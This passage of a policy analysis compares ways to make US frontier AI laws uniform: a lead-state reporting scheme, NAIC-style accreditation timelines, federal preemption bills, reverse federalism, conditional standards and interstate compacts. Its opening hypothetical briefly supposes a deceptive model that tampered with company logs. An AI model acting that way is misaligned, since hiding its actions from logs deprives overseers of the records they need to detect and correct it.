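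In the earlier example, a company had to report to four offices after discovering on Tuesday, March 2, 2027, that a model had tampered with company logs. With New York as its lead state, the company would send one report by 2 p.m. on Friday, and New York would forward it. California would receive the report 12 days before its own deadline. Illinois would have one reason to object, because New York's deadline can also run from when the company formally determines that an incident occurred. New York might need to remove that option.

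California has the most developers and would be a more natural lead state for most of them, but its law would need larger changes. If the company waited until March 17 to report, as California's law allows, New York and Illinois would learn about a deceptive model 12 days later than under their own laws. To meet the standard and qualify as a lead state, California would have to shorten its deadline to 72 hours.

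The table shows which of the company's duties one filing could meet, including those that do not depend on the incident.

| Duty | Could one filing meet it? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Yes | California's 15-day deadline; unclear authority to share reports in California and Illinois |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | One call may already be enough | The right authority depends on where the danger is |
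| Summaries of internal-use risks | Yes, four a year instead of 12 | Illinois limits access to staff with a specific need to know |
| Safety framework and transparency report | One set of documents already works | New York requires more detail in the framework; Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries |
| Annual audit | Yes, but only Illinois requires one | Nothing to save until another state requires an audit |
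| Ownership statement | Mostly | New York and Illinois each ask for the company's offices in the state |
| Fees | No | New York and Illinois each recover their own costs |
| Whistleblower protection | No | The company owes this to its employees |

The design would therefore help most with incident reports and internal-use summaries. After an incident, the company's engineers might also have to answer questions from one office instead of four, which could matter more than filing fewer reports. This would work only if the other agencies trusted the lead state to ask good questions, and peer review is supposed to create that trust.

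The states would also have to decide what happens when the company fails to report. Under New York's federal clause, a developer that relies on a federal rule and breaks it has violated New York law. If all three states took that approach, a single missed report could lead to three penalties of up to $1 million each. Companies would probably ask for one penalty in the lead state. The other attorneys general might refuse, since they would have to rely on the lead state's attorney general to bring the case.

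### A model proposed in spring 2027

Insurance standards can take years to change, and a delay that long would matter more in AI than in insurance. Suppose an association like the NAIC already existed, had a finished model law, and proposed it as an accreditation standard in spring 2027. On the NAIC's normal calendar, the full membership would first vote on the proposal in fall 2027. The association would take comments during 2028 and hold the final vote in fall 2029. After the usual two-year wait, the standard would take effect on January 1, 2032.

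The NAIC's standard on group capital was proposed in March 2021 and took effect in January 2026, about four years and nine months later. Illinois signed SB 315 only about ten months after California signed SB 53. An AI standard on the same schedule as the group capital standard would have been proposed before ChatGPT was released and taken effect three months before Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which CSIS says could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

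The computing threshold could also become outdated. If the computing power used for the largest models doubled every year (an assumed rate), it would grow about 27-fold between spring 2027 and January 2032. A threshold of 10^26 operations might then cover many models that nobody considered advanced. It could also miss smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous.

The 2032 date is a deadline for the slowest states. Others could pass the model as soon as it was ready, as 12 states did with the ORSA act long before accreditation required it. A greater danger than the delay is that the model's text would stay fixed while the standard went through the process. If a state improved its law in 2029, that law might no longer match the version the other states were about to require.

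Waiving the normal procedure could remove the comment year and the second round of votes. If the final vote came in 2027 and legislatures still had their usual two years, the standard would take effect on January 1, 2030.

| Procedure | Final vote | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal calendar | Fall 2029 | January 1, 2032 |
| Waiver that keeps the two-year wait | 2027 | January 1, 2030 |
| Waiver without the two-year wait | 2027 | Whenever the members decide, if legislatures can act in time |

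The members could also waive the two-year wait, but they would gain little if they wanted every state to comply. For example, if the final vote came after the Texas legislature's 2027 session, Texas could not pass the law in a regular session until 2029. A waiver would therefore save about two years, and rarely much more.

Technical manuals could save far more time on later changes, because an association that followed the NAIC's rules could revise them without a waiting period. An AI manual could contain the incident report form, the method for counting computing operations, and instructions for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The association could revise a test within months of learning that models had become too advanced for it.

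The threshold itself would be harder to put in a manual, although it may need to change most. Bommasani and colleagues recommend ways to update thresholds over time and even to replace computing power with another measure. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adopt a different threshold, based for example on a model's test results or the company's size. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature.

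A legislature that would not give this power to its own attorney general is unlikely to give it to an association of officials from other states. Courts might also object, because the threshold determines which companies must obey the law and so is more than a technical detail. New York's office could probably use its rulemaking power to adopt much of the rest of a manual. California's legislature would have to authorize the manual first, because the state's emergency office has much narrower rulemaking power.

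## Federal override and other routes to uniform AI law

Congress could make frontier AI law uniform with one statute, whereas an accreditation standard proposed in spring 2027 would normally take effect in 2032. Its power over interstate commerce allows Congress to regulate AI developers and preempt state laws about them. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a statute, and much of the federal pressure on the states had come from the president.

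### What an executive order can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state whose AI laws count as "onerous" also loses access to some of the money from BEAD, a federal program that funds broadband networks.

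An order like this directs federal officials but does not change state law. A developer that ignored SB 53 could not cite the order as a defense. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. OpenAI, which wants national rules, accepted this limit in a March 2025 filing quoted by National Law Review, writing that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

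On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which existing federal rules could preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November. It concerns the accuracy of AI systems, which the three frontier acts do not regulate, so it would probably have little effect on them.

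Federal pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The legislature had amended the act before, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for replacing it. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

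Despite the order, Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. The order may matter most in states whose leaders are close to the president or already had doubts about a bill.

### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The main House proposal came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

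The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier acts. Federal law would take over their rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, and state attorneys general would help enforce it. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

The draft came closer to replacing the frontier acts than to repealing them. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* found its rules for developers remarkably similar in scope to the three state frameworks. Critics objected more to the draft stopping states from adding further rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within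 hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition from industry and labor groups.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the states' computing threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that it is stricter than the state acts in several ways:

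- Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.
- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding.
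- The maximum civil penalty for most violations would be $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act would still leave out some companies that the states cover. The states set a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The bill lowers that to $50 million but also requires at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. Suppose a software company earns $5 billion a year and has spent $600 million over three years developing a model above the computing threshold. All three states would make it publish a safety framework, but the bill would not. If the bill also preempted state rules on the subject, no state could require the company to publish one.

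The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because the law was in force before the bill existed. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois seem to fall outside the clause. It is less clear whether the clause would preempt the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require.

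Trahan has since moved toward the critics. According to Broadband Breakfast, her office called for "floor preemption" in a summary published on November 19. State laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might cover more companies than the federal act but give them longer to report an incident. The NAIC handles such comparisons with lists of significant elements and a committee that applies them, while a federal floor might leave them to the courts.

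Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a draft bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some models, and override state AI laws. John Thune, the majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In a coalition letter, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a floor that states could exceed.

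By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The committee's top Democrat later released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

| Measure | Effect on the three frontier acts | Status in early December 2026 |
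|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | None directly, but risk of lawsuits and lost broadband money | Signed; no court ruling on a state AI law |
| FTC policy statement | Probably little | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act | Federal rules replace their main duties, with a three-year bar on state rules | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Bars state duties in three areas | Referred to House committees in July |
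| FRONTIER Act with floor preemption | Keeps state laws that are more protective | Outlined in November |
| Senate draft | Overrides them, to an unknown extent | No public text; talks stalled in September |

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, which should help Trahan's version there, but the Senate would still have to agree.

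### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft, proposes that states develop common rules and Congress then adopt them nationally, preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI calls this reverse federalism. The national rules would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, including Illinois's annual audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, would also have to evaluate the most capable models before their release.

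This is more demanding for developers than OpenAI's earlier proposal. In March 2025, according to Insurance Journal, the company wanted the government to offer developers relief from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let it review their models.

States could pass similar AI laws even if Congress never acts. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argues that states can create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirror one another. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to limit these laws to published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warns that extra provisions could lead to a patchwork of different rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy*, citing Politico, describes a state-by-state lobbying effort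 behind the idea.

OpenAI is therefore doing some of what the NAIC does when it promotes a model law. But the laws would regulate OpenAI, so it has an interest in what they leave out. It also cannot penalize a state that changes the text.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) worries most that preemption could come before the federal system is ready. Congress can preempt state laws quickly, but the evaluation methods and qualified auditors that the federal system needs could take years to develop. If preemption came first, developers could spend that time without working state laws or a working federal system.

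OpenAI says that preemption should come once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". But Congress might treat a framework as in place when it passes the statute, well before the agency can do its job. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, with immediate preemption, the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for safety frameworks would not be due until December 28. Some duties are already in the bill's text, so the gap would be smaller than under a statute that left everything to CAISI, but it could last past December 28 because agencies sometimes miss deadlines.

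Khan also objects that the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" is vague enough to cause years of lawsuits over which state laws remain in force. Khan's other objection is that CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would be more likely to miss deadlines when it was busy, so the evaluation would be weakest then.

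Reverse federalism also relies on state experiments that it would then end. If Congress had preempted frontier AI laws in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits in 2026, and OpenAI would not have had that requirement to recommend to Congress. After preemption, any new requirement of this kind would have to start in Congress or a federal agency. OpenAI would leave states free to experiment in other areas, such as youth protection, but not in frontier safety.

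### Conditional federal standards

Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a regulatory law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *New York v. United States* (1992). But it can let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and having a federal agency regulate instead.

The SAFE Act of 2008 gave states this choice for mortgage loan originators, who take applications for home loans and negotiate their terms. Each state had to license originators under a law that met federal minimums, such as those for training, testing and background checks. States had one year to comply, or two if their legislatures met only every other year. If a state failed to act, the Department of Housing and Urban Development would license originators there itself. State regulators wrote a model law that the department accepted, so legislatures knew which text would satisfy it.

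Nearly every state passed a law to comply with the SAFE Act within about eighteen months, and all fifty eventually did. States adopted none of the NAIC models that quickly, not even the reinsurance amendments. The Act put each state's own authority at stake, unlike the 1999 law on insurance agents, which needed only a majority of states to comply. But it also came during a mortgage crisis, and state regulators had opened a shared licensing system months earlier. Many states already licensed mortgage companies and had agencies that wanted to keep the work.

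The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 made a similar offer with a very different result. The federal safety agency, OSHA, regulates private workplaces unless a state runs an approved plan that is at least as effective as federal rules. OSHA can pay up to half the cost of the plan and can withdraw its approval. More than fifty years later, only 21 states and Puerto Rico run plans covering private employers. A few others cover only state and local government workers.

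A state saves money and trouble by leaving workplace safety to OSHA, and many legislatures seem content to do so. Many would probably leave frontier AI to a federal agency too. California, New York and Illinois have laws and agencies to protect, but Ohio would lose nothing it now has if a federal agency supervised developers there. Still, federal rules would cover every state that chose not to run its own program, so a few states could experiment without leaving the rest unregulated.

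The workplace act also limits how far those experiments can burden national companies. States may exceed federal standards, but a stricter standard for products sold across state lines must be necessary because of local conditions and must not unduly burden interstate commerce. A frontier AI statute could use a similar rule to let states demand better incident reports while stopping them from requiring different versions of a model.

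### Funding conditions

Congress can also use money to influence state laws. In 1984 it told the transportation secretary to withhold some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld this in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), partly because a state stood to lose only a small share of its highway money. By 1988 every state had complied. But in 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money to make them expand the program.

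The broadband condition in Trump's order is legally weaker because the president, not Congress, wrote it, and states can argue that the broadband statute does not allow it. The condition also gives legislatures no text to enact, so it could make their laws more alike mainly by discouraging them from passing any.

Congress could instead pay states to enact a common frontier AI act. This would give states without developers a reason to join, which is hard to do through accreditation. But if a majority in Congress wanted uniform AI rules across the states, it might find it simpler to write them into federal law.

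### Deference clauses and compacts

States can reduce conflicts with future federal rules without waiting for Congress to preempt state law. The three frontier acts already have clauses for accepting certain federal rules in place of their own. These clauses are part of state statutes, so each legislature can repeal its clause.

These clauses would work well with floor preemption. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act but let stricter state laws stand, California and New York could accept incident reports filed under the Act, and the Act's annual audit might satisfy Illinois. A developer could do most of its reporting once, and each state would keep the power to add duties later. State agencies would still have to decide whether the federal rules were good enough.

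The clauses have no effect until suitable federal rules exist, and writing those rules could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but according to Khan, its definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later.

An interstate compact could make states' commitments to one another firmer. Each legislature enacts the same agreement, which binds the state like a contract until it withdraws under the agreement's terms. The Constitution requires congressional consent for compacts, but the Supreme Court has applied this requirement only to compacts that increase state power at the federal government's expense. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Court upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved.

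A compact that did no more than let developers file one report for several states could therefore probably do without congressional consent. Going without consent would be riskier for a compact that let a commission block the release of models, especially if the federal government claimed that the compact interfered with national security. Consent can also give a compact the force of federal law, which would help with the Colorado Supreme Court's objection to a compact commission overriding state statutes. But asking for consent gives Congress a chance to refuse or add conditions.

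More than forty states have joined the insurance compact at issue in that case, but California and New York stayed out for at least its first fifteen years. A frontier AI compact would need California to join, because many of the leading developers are based there.

### How the routes compare with accreditation

The times in the table for federal routes start when Congress acts, which makes them look faster than they may turn out to be.

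| Route | Likely speed | Floor or ceiling | Room for state experiments | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Nearly five years for a new standard | Floor | Wide | Any legislature, for its own state |
| Outright preemption | Once the statute takes effect | Ceiling | Little on the subjects it covers | Either house of Congress or, usually, the president |
| Floor preemption | Once the statute takes effect | Floor | Wide above the federal minimum | Same |
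| Reverse federalism | Several years of state laws, then a statute | Ceiling in the end | Wide until Congress acts | Congress; legislatures that do not copy the text |
| Conditional standards | About 18 months for most states under the SAFE Act | Usually a floor | Fairly wide | Congress; a state can decline, but federal rules then apply |
| Funding conditions | About four years for the drinking age | Depends on the condition | Depends on the condition | Congress; any state willing to lose the money |
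| Deference clauses | When suitable federal rules exist | Neither | Wide | Any state; federal agencies that do not write the rules |
| Compact | Depends on each legislature | Often both | Little on the subjects it covers | Any legislature, for its own state; sometimes Congress |

Developers who want a single set of rules should prefer outright preemption, and people who fear that Congress will set weak rules should prefer a federal floor that states can exceed. Accreditation is slow and lets states set stricter rules, but a failure to agree in Washington, like the senators' in September, would not by itself stop it. States could start with peer review and shared filings now and fit them into a federal system later. OSHA, a federal agency, already does a kind of accreditation when it approves state plans.

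### Would a federal threat help?

Fear of Congress helped state insurance regulators organize after the 1988 inquiry. Congress's complaint was that the states regulated insurance too weakly, and they could answer it by passing better laws and staffing their departments properly. A credible federal threat may not help in the same way with AI, because the Trump administration's complaint is that states regulate AI too much, and the simplest answer to that is to pass fewer laws.

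The likely effect also depends on what a state could keep by acting. Suppose Ohio is considering a copy of SB 53 and expects Congress to pass a frontier AI law within a year:

- If Congress will preempt all state rules on the subject, Ohio's law may last only a few months, so the legislature has little reason to spend time on it.
- If Congress will set a floor higher than SB 53, the copy will give way too. Only a stricter law would survive, which rewards Ohio for being different from the other states.
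- If Congress will let Ohio supervise developers only under a law that meets a federal minimum, Ohio has a reason to adopt the common text, provided it wants the job.

States have some reason to act even under the first possibility. The Obernolte-Trahan draft borrowed heavily from the three state acts, so states that agree on a text may influence the federal rules that replace their own. That could appeal to legislators who care more about the rules than about which government enforces them, but less to state agencies, which would be helping to write rules they would no longer enforce.

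Coordination among states may also fail to prevent federal preemption. OpenAI sees matching state laws as a step toward a federal statute, and each state that passes one makes it easier to argue that Congress should adopt the same text. In 1991, insurance commissioners could hope that a strong accreditation program would persuade Congress to leave regulation to the states. State AI officials have less reason for that hope, because some of the companies calling for uniform state laws also want Congress to take over.

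A threat of federal override would probably be most effective at getting states to coordinate if it resembled the SAFE Act, with a published minimum, a deadline and separate consequences for each state. It would also have to leave states with authority they wanted to keep. The FRONTIER Act would not put that kind of pressure on a state, because it gives state attorneys general a share of enforcement whether or not their legislatures pass anything.
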